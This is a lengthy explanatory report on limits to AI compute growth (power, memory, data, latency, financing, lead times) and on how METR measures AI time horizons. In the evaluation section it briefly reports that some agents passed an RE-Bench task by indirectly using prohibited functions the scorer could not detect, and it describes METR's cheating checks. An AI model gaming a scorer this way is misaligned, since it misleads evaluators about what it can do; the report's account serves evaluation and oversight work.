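Local opposition is also hard to overcome with money. A news report cited by EPRI described a lawsuit against xAI for running more than 400 megawatts of gas turbines without permits. Some places have imposed moratoria on new data centres, and opponents of the moratoria are challenging them in court as unconstitutional. In *14 Ways of Looking at AI*, a former US congressman argues that voters may not accept a trillion-dollar grid expansion or a nearby nuclear plant for a technology they expect to take their jobs. He cites polls in which 70–90% of Americans are sceptical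 of AI. Local opposition has not visibly slowed the largest sites, but it could grow as they do, and forecasts based on past construction would miss this.

### Training across several sites

A developer that can't get 10 gigawatts in one place could split the training run across several sites. Each site would process part of every batch of data, then exchange updates with the others so that they all keep the same version of the model.

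The capacity of the links between distant data centres limits the size of a training run more than the distance does. Epoch AI considered an 11,000-kilometre fibre-optic loop connecting data centres across the United States. Signal travel would add 110 milliseconds to each exchange of updates, which leaves time for 240 million updates in 300 days, enough for a run of 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. With a single current network switch at each site, however, exchanging updates for a model of 16 trillion parameters would take about 5 seconds, and the largest feasible run would be only 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Dozens of better switches would raise that to between 3 × 10²⁹ and 2 × 10³¹ FLOP and would cost little compared with the chips.

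Google has trained Gemini models across data centres in separate metropolitan areas, and EPRI reports that Google has built clusters with sites 15 to 50 miles apart. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, from October 2025, outlines a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres. Epoch AI expects developers to build sites of several gigawatts first. Developers' preference for single sites may mean that good locations are still available.

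Splitting a run helps with local power shortages, but the developer still needs the same total power. Volunteers with home computers probably couldn't supply a frontier run either. At 60 megabits per second, a typical home upload speed, sending one full update of a 16-trillion-parameter model would take about 25 days. Researchers have ways to send less data, and Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* finds that such projects are growing about 20× a year but are still unlikely to gather frontier amounts of compute this decade.

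*Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a pessimistic case that assumes a training run can't be split efficiently between data centres. If each new generation of data centres and power plants takes four years to build and has ten times as many chips, the number of chips can grow only 1.8× a year. That is still slightly faster than the 1.6× a year that Pilz and colleagues measured for the number of chips in the largest supercomputers. With chips also improving 1.6× a year, computing power would grow 2.9× a year. The essay's limit would rule out growth of 5× a year, but it would still let supercomputers grow as fast as they have in the past.

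### Chips and memory

An AI chip combines logic, which does the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which hold the data and feed it to the logic quickly. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the logic and joins it to the memory in a step called advanced packaging. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory. A shortage of any one part limits the number of finished chips.

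Epoch AI calculated that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. If one lab could get a fifth of the world's supply, the world would need about 100 million. Epoch AI expected AI chip production to grow 30–100% a year, in line with plans for packaging and memory, and newer chips to be faster. In its central case, a single run could use 100 million H100-equivalents.

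That case assumes that one run could use about 26% of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a frontier run used only about 2.5% of installed capacity. At that share, the central estimate would fall from 9 × 10²⁹ to about 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP. However, supply has grown quickly, and *AI in 2030* projects a world total of 600 million H100-equivalents in 2030. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would then need 3.3% of them, slightly more than the 2025 share.

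Packaging capacity, the main bottleneck when Epoch AI wrote its 2024 study, has since grown at the top of the expected range. The study projected that TSMC would be able to package about 34,000 wafers (the silicon discs on which chips are made) a month at the end of 2024. *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* cites the market research firm TrendForce's estimate of 120,000–140,000 by the end of 2026, with capacity nearly doubling each year. TrendForce expected the shortfall to narrow from about 20% to 10% over 2026.

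High-bandwidth memory (HBM) became the bottleneck. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used nearly all of the world's HBM in the second half of 2025. Their spending on chip components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Newer chips also use more HBM; Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200.

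HBM production is hard to expand because HBM uses three to four times as many wafers as ordinary memory (Sean, 2026, *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*). TrendForce expects the price to rise from $1.67 to $3.70 per gigabit in 2027. At those prices, the cost of the memory in one B300 would rise from about $3,800 to $8,500.

Industry forecasts differ on when the memory shortage will end. Epoch AI expected it to last through 2027. *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (Herbst, 2026) reports that the chief executive of the memory company Team Group sees little chance that supply will meet demand before late 2028. *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years* (Wang, 2026) reports that both manufacturers expect shortages to persist despite higher investment, because new capacity is slow to come online. DIGITIMES's *Weekly news roundup*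 (2026) mentions 2030 as a possibility. Memory companies benefit when customers fear a shortage, so their forecasts deserve some caution. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) also raises the risk of overcapacity later.

Memory supply is a stronger reason than power supply to doubt that growth can continue, because a developer can install gas turbines but can't build its own memory factory. But AI companies can outbid other buyers for memory. *Intel CEO warns of 2027 memory crunch and tighter CPU supply* (Fan, 2026) reports that higher costs have already spread to smartphones and laptops. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines. The computing power sold each quarter kept growing about 2.5× a year while memory was short.

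If the shortage stopped growth and annual sales stayed at their 2026 level, the world would have bought about 150 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2029. That total includes about 20 million bought by the end of 2025, about 13 million of them in that year, and 33 million in each of the next four years, assuming sales grow 2.5× in 2026. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need 13% of the total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 10–15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, so a leading developer could barely manage such a run by using nearly all its chips. A complete halt in sales growth would make the 2024 estimate very hard to reach, while a milder slowdown would leave some room.

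The supply of logic wafers may tighten next. The four big chip designers used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025, but Nvidia's Rubin chips will move to TSMC's more advanced 3-nanometre process. Epoch AI expects this capacity to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years. Here too, AI companies could outbid phone and PC makers, which use much of the supply.

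### Data

At the usual ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs roughly 820 trillion tokens. The largest known datasets in 2024 had about 15 trillion. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text after removing duplicates, enough for a run of 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP at the same ratio.

The researchers filled the gap with images and video. They counted about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video on the internet and valued each image or second at 22 tokens, which adds about 440 trillion tokens. The 22-token value is the weakest number in the study, because the researchers considered anything from 2 to 290 plausible. The addition could therefore be anywhere from 40 trillion to 5,800 trillion tokens. They also acknowledged that images and video may do little to improve a model's reasoning.

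Human text may well run out before 2030, as Epoch AI accepts in *AI in 2030*. Language-model datasets have grown 2.7× a year, and at that rate a dataset of 15 trillion tokens in mid-2024 would pass 500 trillion around the end of 2027. Developers can reuse text several times, but this delays the shortage only for a limited time.

Developers have responded by having models generate their own training data. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model checks the answers, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. People then need to supply only the problems and a way to check the answers. To train its R1 model to reason, the Chinese company DeepSeek used an estimated tens of millions of tokens of human-written material, from which the model generated trillions of tokens. EPRI notes that this kind of training also improves with scale,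 so total training compute could keep growing even if training on human text slowed.

Developers who run short of text can generate synthetic data, but this takes more compute. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that generating a full training set of sufficient quality would take about as much compute as training on it, doubling the total. OpenAI's models were producing around 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024, or 36 trillion a year, about 4% of what a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need. The world's capacity to run models has grown severalfold since then, but Epoch AI found in May 2026 that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Developers who generate training data therefore have to take capacity away from paying customers.

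Sceptics doubt that a model can learn much from its own output, because it can only generate what it already finds fairly likely, and repeated training on such data may make it worse, a problem known as model collapse. Checking the answers is the best way to address this, because a correct proof or a working program contains information that the model did not reliably have before. This works well in mathematics and coding. It is less certain to work where answers are hard to check, since the checker's errors limit how good the data can get. Data could therefore hold back some abilities even if total training compute keeps growing.

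### The latency wall

A language model processes data through layers in sequence, and each layer needs the result of the one before. More chips can share the work within a layer, but they can't start a layer early. During training, data passes through the layers forwards and then backwards, which takes eight large multiplications in sequence per layer. Epoch AI estimated the minimum delay for each multiplication at 13.7 microseconds, including communication between chips in the same server, which adds up to about 110 microseconds per layer.

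Developers get around this delay by processing many tokens in a batch, but beyond a certain size, making batches larger barely improves training. Epoch AI assumed batches of 60 million tokens. A model with 700 trillion parameters would need 14 quadrillion tokens, or about 230 million batches. In a nine-month run, that leaves a tenth of a second per batch, enough for roughly 850 layers at 120 microseconds each. Such a run would use 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, which is the limit at that delay. Communication between servers raises the delay to as much as 400 microseconds per layer and lowers the limit to about 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

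The batch size is the weakest assumption, because it comes from speculation about how OpenAI trained GPT-4. If useful batches get larger as models do, the latency limit is about ten times higher. Engineers can also shorten the delay by putting more chips in each server or connecting them more directly, and they might be able to use fewer layers, though no amount of money makes signals travel faster than light. Even the low end of Epoch AI's range, 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, is 15 times the largest training run that the other limits allow.

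### Which limit comes first

In 2024, Epoch AI expected power to run short first and chips second. By late 2026 the order had reversed. Memory is already limiting chip production and will probably do so through at least 2027. Advanced logic may be the next constraint.

Power is the next constraint on the largest training runs. At EPRI's central growth rate, a single run would need more power than a 5-gigawatt campus could supply in early 2029, or in early 2030 at its lowest rate. Developers would then have to split runs across sites or find exceptional ones, and local opposition could force them to do so sooner.

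Data is harder to place in this order. Human text could run short around 2028, before power does, but this would limit the growth of training compute only if synthetic data worked poorly outside mathematics and code. The latency wall would be the last limit reached. Training runs would reach the low end of its range at the end of 2030 if they grew 5× a year, and in 2033 if they grew 3×.

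## Can the money keep growing, and does building take too long?

Investors can probably pay for another year or two of growth near the recent pace, but they can't sustain that pace until 2030 unless AI starts earning several trillion dollars a year. Construction times for data centres and chip factories could slow growth sooner, but had not visibly done so by late 2026.

### Spending and commitments

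Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion in 2025 on capital investment, which means long-lived assets, here mostly data centres and chips. Morales (2026), in *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure*, reported that this spending was expected to reach $745 billion in 2026. The companies' plans in late October, listed by Fortune in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026), add up to as much as $740 billion, 1.8 times the 2025 figure.

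This pace is recent. Capital spending by the hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data centres, rose from $97 billion in 2020 to $154 billion in 2023, then grew 1.6× in 2024 and 1.7× in 2025, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. Analysts did not foresee the size of the next rise, and raised their consensus forecast for 2026 from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July (The Next Web, 2026).

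The companies have also signed contracts for later years. In *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*, Stanciuc (2026) counts $1.3 trillion of future leases and $1.9 trillion of other orders at the same four companies and Oracle. Alphabet's commitments grew nearly eightfold in a year, to more than $1 trillion. But some leases run for 30 years and some orders are unrelated to data centres, so the total is a poor guide to spending before 2030.

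AI labs mostly rent their computing power. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Epoch AI estimates that this spending grows 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× at OpenAI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. These budgets overlap with the hyperscalers' capital spending, because much of the labs' rent goes to the hyperscalers.

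### What continued growth would cost

If the four companies' spending kept growing 1.8× a year from $740 billion, it would reach $7.8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI puts $1 trillion at about 3% of US output and almost 1% of world output. The table uses those ratios, and its last column shows the analysts' consensus from Vanguard's chart.

| Year | Spending at 1.8× a year | Share of current US output | Share of current world output | Analysts' consensus |
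|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.74 trillion | 2% | 0.7% | $0.78 trillion |
| 2027 | $1.3 trillion | 4% | 1% | $1.1 trillion |
| 2028 | $2.4 trillion | 7% | 2% | $1.2 trillion |
| 2029 | $4.3 trillion | 13% | 4% | $1.1 trillion |
| 2030 | $7.8 trillion | 23% | 7% | $1.2 trillion |

The United States now invests about a fifth of its output in everything from houses to roads. Four companies could hardly spend more than that amount on data centres unless AI had already made the economy much larger.

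The revenue needed to pay for this depends on how long the equipment lasts. If it lasts five years and investors want a 10% annual return, each dollar of spending must bring in about 26 cents a year. Spending from 2026 to 2030 would total $16.6 trillion, so it would have to bring in $4.4 trillion a year after covering the cost of electricity, staff and research. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) cites an estimate that the whole generative AI market was earning almost $200 billion a year in mid-2026. That revenue would have to grow 22-fold in five years, or about 1.85× a year.

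By the same rule, the $1.15 trillion that the companies spent or planned for 2025 and 2026 requires about $300 billion a year. AI revenue did not yet cover that, but it was growing fast enough to do so soon. The rule is also somewhat too strict, because buildings outlast chips and the companies use some of the equipment for search and advertising.

A very large training run in 2030 would take much less money than continuing the trend. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build, so the 6 gigawatts that Epoch AI expected for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would cost around $230 billion. The hyperscalers could afford that even if their spending levelled off at $1.1–1.2 trillion a year, as analysts expect, although a developer would also need other chips for research and for serving customers. If training compute instead grew 5× a year until mid-2030, a single run would need about 48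 gigawatts, which would cost $1.8 trillion.

Level spending would still slow the growth of computing power. AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so the computing power that companies buy would grow 1.3× a year instead of 2.5×. If spending stayed level from 2027, companies would buy about a seventh as much new computing power in 2030 as they would if the recent trend continued.

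Anthropic's fourfold annual growth is even harder to extend. From a starting rate of $40 billion a year, it would cost about $100 billion over the twelve months to September 2027 and more than $12 trillion by the end of 2030. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports commitments of $895.4 billion, of which $69.8 billion falls due in those twelve months and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. These commitments cover about two-thirds of the one-year cost but less than 4% of the cost to 2030. Anthropic can sign more contracts, but it has not yet committed to the spending needed for several more years of fourfold growth.

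### Revenue and demand

The case for continued growth starts with revenue. You and Bye estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic together earned $6.5 billion a year at the start of 2025, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. The total is inexact because Anthropic counts everything that customers pay for its models through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its own share, but this difference can't explain a 16-fold rise.

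Revenue could still level off soon. Much of the rise in 2026 came from coding agents, which write and run software with little supervision, and this growth may fade once most programmers have them. But each new ability could also open another market. If the two labs' revenue kept tripling each year, it would match the size of the world economy in about six years, so either the growth slows before then or AI transforms the economy (You and Bye).

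Anthropic's growth has slowed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, up 47% from the second quarter, after a rise of 144% the quarter before. Growth of 47% a quarter is still 4.7× a year, faster than Anthropic's compute spending is growing. Growth may have slowed more sharply within the quarter. Press reports put annualised revenue at $65 billion at the end of July, which implies about $5.4 billion for that month. August and September would then have averaged $5.8 billion each. The comparison is rough, because companies calculate annualised revenue in different ways.

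Demand for computing power may also be growing faster than supply. In Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimated how many tokens the world's chips could generate. They considered 3.4 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, about 40% of the world's AI computing power, and assumed that all ran Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model. They estimated the time for each batch of requests as the time needed for arithmetic or the time needed to move data from memory, whichever was longer. Finally, they used 111 measured runs of a similar model to correct for real-world inefficiency.

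The chips could generate 20 billion tokens a second if each request contained 8,000 tokens of text, but only 500 million if each contained 128,000, as in a long coding session. Emberson and Sevilla expected this capacity to grow 3.4× a year.

Their figures for demand are rougher. About 14 million software engineers use AI every day. If all of them used it as heavily as Meta's employees or Apple's engineers reportedly can, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. Token use at Google and across the industry had been growing about 10× a year.

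These ranges are too wide to predict when a shortage would begin. At those growth rates, the ratio of demand to supply grows by a factor of 2.9 a year. Demand would take more than four years to catch up with supply under the lowest demand and highest supply estimates, but it was already eight times supply under the highest demand and lowest supply estimates. Developers can also serve many requests with smaller models, which need less computing power per token.

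Prices are better evidence of a shortage. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30% in early 2026, and Anthropic reduced its customers' usage limits at peak times. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that even record capital spending was not buying enough compute to meet demand.

Despite the shortage, labs have not been able to charge whatever they like. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue growth by about $600 million, according to Nolan. OpenAI cut the prices of two recent models after business customers moved work to cheaper Chinese ones, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*.

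### Cash flow, debt and share prices

The hyperscalers may soon be unable to pay for growth out of their own earnings. Epoch AI found that their capital spending had grown 70% a year since early 2023, while their operating cash flow, the money their businesses bring in before investment, had grown 23%. If those trends continued, spending at the five companies would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Alphabet's would do so in early 2027 and Meta's in the third quarter of 2027.

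Alphabet and Meta reached negative free cash flow sooner. Stanciuc reports that by October 2026 both were investing more than their operations brought in. They can still be profitable, because accountants spread the cost of equipment over several years. But to keep increasing their spending, they must use savings, borrow or sell shares. Alphabet has already raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*, and FactSet (2026) describes a wider shift towards debt, share sales and leasing.

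If spending and cash flow both start at about $800 billion a year and keep to their trends, the gap that outside money would have to fill is nearly $400 billion after one year and $1.1 trillion after two.

Lenders have so far been willing to lend, especially when a supplier shares the risk. In Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Campbell Hutcheson traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Investors committed $34.5 billion to buy Google TPUs, which Anthropic leases for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom will cover most of the losses on $30 billion of that debt. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres, and Google provides similar support for that debt.

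Investors also lent $4.5 billion without Broadcom's support, at 8.5% interest compared with 5.75% on most of the supported debt. Hutcheson concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. Broadcom and its partners want to extend the scheme to more than 20 gigawatts by 2028, which would cost about $760 billion at $38 billion per gigawatt.

Such guarantees would be less reliable in a downturn. If demand for AI fell, Anthropic might struggle to pay, its used chips would lose value and Broadcom's own sales would drop, all at the same time.

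Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. The loss includes a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations, so it is not strong evidence of trouble. The fall in Anthropic's adjusted operating margin from 19% to 15% is a better indicator of how the business is doing, and Nolan attributes it largely to expensive short-term compute. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit, about twice its committed payments for the following year.

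Shareholders have become more cautious. The Nasdaq Composite index fell 5.5% on 5 November 2026, to about 12% below its October record, as The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Chip shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). After another drop on 4 December, the Nasdaq was slightly below its 5 November level, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens* (2026).

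Lower share prices make it more expensive to raise money by selling shares. By October, Anthropic's was the only large technology listing still scheduled for the autumn, according to KSL's *Analysis-Anthropic IPO stands alone as AI market jitters sideline others*. In November, dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Reportedly Retracts Nearly $70 Bln IPO Plan* (2026) reported that Anthropic had planned to raise nearly $70 billion. A few bad months for shares don't stop construction that companies have already financed, but a long slump would reduce what they can start in 2027 and 2028.

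### Longer lead times

Even with enough money, a lab has to wait for its computing power. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued that this wait, or lead time, is longer for larger investments because they depend on things that take longer to build.

| What the lab needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
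| Rented chips | under $30 million | about 0 years |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 years |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory (a "fab") | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new cutting-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Taken together, these estimates add roughly one year of lead time for every tenfold increase in investment.

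Long lead times alone need not slow growth for long, because a lab could order its next data centre before the last one opened. Capacity would arrive later but grow just as fast. Edelman and Ho therefore also rely on the claim that investors scale up in steps. Nobody knows what a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, so investors pay for perhaps a tenfold increase and see what the resulting products earn before paying for more. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sought $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief.

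Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, described the same uncertainty in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's CFO reveals the compute gamble that could sink any AI company* (2026), saying that one to two years ahead, "the range of outcomes starts to be really, really wide". A lab can therefore lose more by guessing wrong when lead times are longer. For example, a lab whose demand grows 10% a month will need 1.4 times as much compute after one year as a lab whose demand grows 7%, 1.9 times as much after two years, and 3.8 times as much after four.

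Edelman and Ho estimated that OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and was increasing it 2.2× a year. At that rate the company would have $1 trillion worth around 2030, but they expected longer lead times to delay this until around 2035.

A simple calculation reproduces the later date. Suppose a lab starts with $15 billion in September 2025, multiplies its compute by 2.2 in each round of investment, and finishes each round before starting the next. The first round takes a year. Lead time grows by one year for each tenfold increase in compute, so each 2.2-fold increase adds 0.34 years (log₁₀ 2.2 ≈ 0.34).

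| Round | Length | Compute at the end | Date | Date if every round took a year | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 years | $33 billion | September 2026 | September 2026 | 2.2× |
| 2 | 1.3 years | $73 billion | January 2028 | September 2027 | 1.8× |
| 3 | 1.7 years | $160 billion | September 2029 | September 2028 | 1.6× |
| 4 | 2.0 years | $351 billion | October 2031 | September 2029 | 1.5× |
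| 5 | 2.4 years | $773 billion | early 2034 | September 2030 | 1.4× |

The lab passes $1 trillion around the start of 2035. Edelman and Ho also consider it plausible that a tenfold increase adds only four months, in which case the lab reaches that amount in 2032.

Their forecast is for a lab's total stock of compute. Training runs could keep growing 5× a year for another year or two if labs used a larger share of their chips for training.

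### Growth since the lead-time forecast

Labs sped up after Edelman and Ho published their forecast in September 2025. OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 is three times its 2025 level, well above the 2.2× growth that Edelman and Ho's forecast started from. Epoch AI found no clear slowdown in the world's new computing capacity, which was still doubling every 9 months in October 2026.

This counts against an early slowdown, but less than it seems. Many of the data centres that opened in 2026 resulted from decisions companies made a year or two earlier, so longer waits may not affect growth until later. Higher prices also account for part of the rise in spending. Anthropic's short-term compute, which cost it $5 billion in the third quarter alone, is significantly more expensive than compute under its multi-year contracts.

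Labs have also avoided lead times by renting on a scale that Edelman and Ho did not expect. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent xAI's entire Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. But a lab can only do this when another company has spare computing power. Renting is one way for labs to take a larger share of the world's chips, and that share can't grow forever.

The best reply to Edelman and Ho is that companies can commit money before they see the returns. Anthropic announced its $50 billion investment programme, more than five times its annual revenue at the time, and arranged much of the financing before revenue surged.

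Competition encourages such bets. In December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, criticised unnamed rivals for "YOLO-ing", or spending recklessly. OpenAI later told investors that it had a large compute advantage over Anthropic, according to taekim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. Because Anthropic had been cautious, it then had to buy expensive short-term compute to meet demand.

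Early commitment is harder to arrange for chip factories because chipmakers decide whether to build them and bear much of the loss if demand is lower than expected four or five years later. No lab has yet invested $300 billion, the level at which Edelman and Ho expect new factories to become necessary, so the longest lead times in their argument remain untested.

### Deliberate limits

Governments or developers could also slow growth on purpose. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he proposed giving the government power to block risky training. He also proposed requiring labs to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help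 build the next one.

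## How is an AI system's time horizon measured?

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, introduced the time horizon in March 2025 to measure the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs AI agents on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the agents' success to the time people needed. It usually reports the task lengths at which the curve predicts success rates of 50% and 80%.

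By this measure, AI went from 2-second tasks in 2019 to tasks of about 12 hours in February 2026. The measurement then became much less precise, because the best systems could do most of the longest tasks METR had.

### Choosing the tasks

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used an original suite, now called TH1, of 170 tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Most came from HCAST, a collection of tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours. Seven came from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems that all count as eight hours long. The researchers also wrote 66 single-step tasks that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, to measure early models such as GPT-2, which could do almost nothing longer.

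| Human time | Example task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data between two formats, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a program for testing trading strategies 30 times faster by rewriting parts of it for a graphics chip |

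Each task has instructions, any files the agent needs, and a program that scores the result. The task has to be self-contained, so that someone who has never seen the project can do it. METR keeps most of the tasks private so that developers don't train models on them, deliberately or by accident.

These rules make the measurement repeatable, but they exclude much of what makes real work hard. None of the tasks involves working with or against other agents, few penalize a single mistake, and the environment seldom changes while the agent works.

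A task also has to be one coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

### Timing people

METR hires contractors to attempt the HCAST tasks. The contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They work in the same software environment as the AI agents and earn bonuses for succeeding and for beating other contractors' times. METR records their screens and audio to prevent cheating. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that a task typically gets about four attempts.

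The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts. For n attempts, this is the nth root of the product of their times. If three people succeed in 1, 2 and 8 hours, the geometric mean is about 2.5 hours and the ordinary average is about 3.7, so one slow attempt counts for less. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because it better predicted AI models' success.

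Leaving out failed attempts probably makes long tasks look shorter than they are. Often fewer than half the attempts at these tasks succeed, and some of the people who failed might have needed much more time. Kwa and colleagues left the failures out because many had little to do with the task's difficulty. Some contractors lacked the right expertise, and the payment scheme rewarded contractors for giving up early and moving on to an easier task.

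The researchers also calculated a time horizon for the contractors, using the same method as for AI. It was only about 1.5 hours, although METR paid for up to eight hours per task. The researchers consider the 1.5-hour figure artificially low, for the same reasons. Even so, an AI system with an eight-hour horizon has done better on these tasks than the contractors did.

The other two groups of tasks needed different timing. On RE-Bench, people had a fixed eight hours to get the best score they could, so an AI agent succeeds if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. METR's own staff did the shortest tasks in a web app that stopped the clock as soon as they chose an answer, because the usual setup adds several seconds or more to each attempt, which is longer than a two-second task itself takes.

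When METR has no reliable human time for a task, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking that the task worked. In the original study, 21 tasks had estimated times. Nguyen and Fithian estimate that 29% of tasks in the 2026 version of the suite do, or about 66 of 228.

### Running the agents and checking for cheating

A language model on its own only produces text, so METR connects it to a scaffold, a program that lets it run commands, read the results and decide what to do next. Staff try the model on a small set of practice tasks, choose a scaffold that suits it, and fix failures that have nothing to do with its ability. They then run it on a separate set of test tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each agent now gets six independent runs per task, compared with about eight in the original study. Each run has a time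 limit and a token limit.

Some agents get a passing score without doing the task properly. For example, one RE-Bench task prohibits certain functions, and some models have used them indirectly in ways the scoring program could not detect. METR looks for such runs with keyword searches, language models and manual checks. Several people then review suspicious runs and decide whether to change their scores. Staff also check that the agent had enough tokens to finish. The whole evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks.

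Each run must count as a success or a failure to fit the curve, but some tasks give partial scores. METR converts these scores into successes and failures using a threshold for each task. On HCAST, the threshold is the same target that the contractors had to reach.

### Fitting the curve

Agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. METR describes this with a logistic curve, which Nguyen and Fithian write in this form:

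logit p = a − b log₂ t

Here p is the agent's probability of success and t is the time the task takes a human. The logit of p is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The number a is higher for more capable agents, and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR uses logistic regression to choose the a and b that best fit each agent's passes and failures.

Similar tasks could distort the fit. For example, HCAST has several tasks about making crosswords of different sizes, and an agent that can do one can probably do the others. METR groups such tasks into families and divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts 4 times as much as a single unrelated task, instead of 16 times.

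The horizons follow from the formula. At a 50% chance of success the odds are 1 to 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0:

0 = a − b log₂ t, so t = 2^(a/b)

At 80% the odds are 4 to 1:

ln 4 = a − b log₂ t, so t = 2^((a − ln 4)/b)

Suppose an agent has a = 4.2 and b = 0.6, with t in minutes. Its 50% horizon is 2^(4.2/0.6) = 2⁷ = 128 minutes. Its 80% horizon is 2^((4.2 − ln 4)/0.6) ≈ 2^4.69, or about 26 minutes. The table shows the rest of this agent's curve.

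| Human time for the task | log₂ t | logit p | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0 | 4.2 | 99% |
| 8 minutes | 3 | 2.4 | 92% |
| 32 minutes | 5 | 1.2 | 77% |
| 128 minutes | 7 | 0 | 50% |
| 8.5 hours | 9 | −1.2 | 23% |
| 34 hours | 11 | −2.4 | 8% |

The agent still completes about a quarter of 8.5-hour tasks and fails about a quarter of half-hour tasks. Its success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, so a horizon marks one point in that decline rather than a sharp limit on what the agent can do.

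The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon is 2^(ln 4 / b), so it depends only on b. In the example it is about 5. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 50% horizons were 4 to 6 times as long as their 80% horizons, which corresponds to b between about 0.54 and 0.69.

The same formula gives a 99% horizon of 38 seconds for this agent. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them accurately would take many more very short tasks, and because a few faulty tasks could change the result.

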